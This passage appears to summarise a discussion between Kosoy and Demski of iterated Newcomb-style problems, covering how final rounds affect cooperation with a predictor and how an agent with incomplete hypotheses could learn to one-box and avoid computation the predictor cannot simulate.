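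He also noted that a known final round can undo cooperation in many earlier ones. This depends on the predictor. If it copies the agent's previous choice, one-boxing in the second-to-last round still fills the final box, so the agent two-boxes only in the final round. If the predictor foresees two-boxing in the final round, it leaves that round's box empty whatever the agent does earlier. The agent then gains nothing by one-boxing in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

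Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. She thought it would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, in which case it would again learn that one-boxing earns more. Demski suggested that the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, chosen at random. It might notice that deciding early leads to better results in some of them. If it noticed too late, two-boxing would probably be the best it could do.

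Kosoy then described how one of her agents could learn not to compute. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that needs more computation than the predictor can manage. If it fails, the predictor might, for example, forecast two-boxing by default. The agent works with incomplete hypotheses, each describing only part of its environment, and acts on the one that guarantees the highest payoff.

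In the box problem, one hypothesis is "if I run no computationally demanding programs and one-box, the box is full". It fits every round the agent has seen and guarantees $1,000,000. The agent might also learn the exact rule that links its own state to the forecast, but that rule doesn't specify what the state will be, so it guarantees only $1,000 and doesn't change what the agent does. The agent therefore learns to one-box and not run the demanding programs. Learning this takes many rounds and a prior under which running a program can have side effects. Kosoy considers such a prior more realistic but says it also has a drawback.
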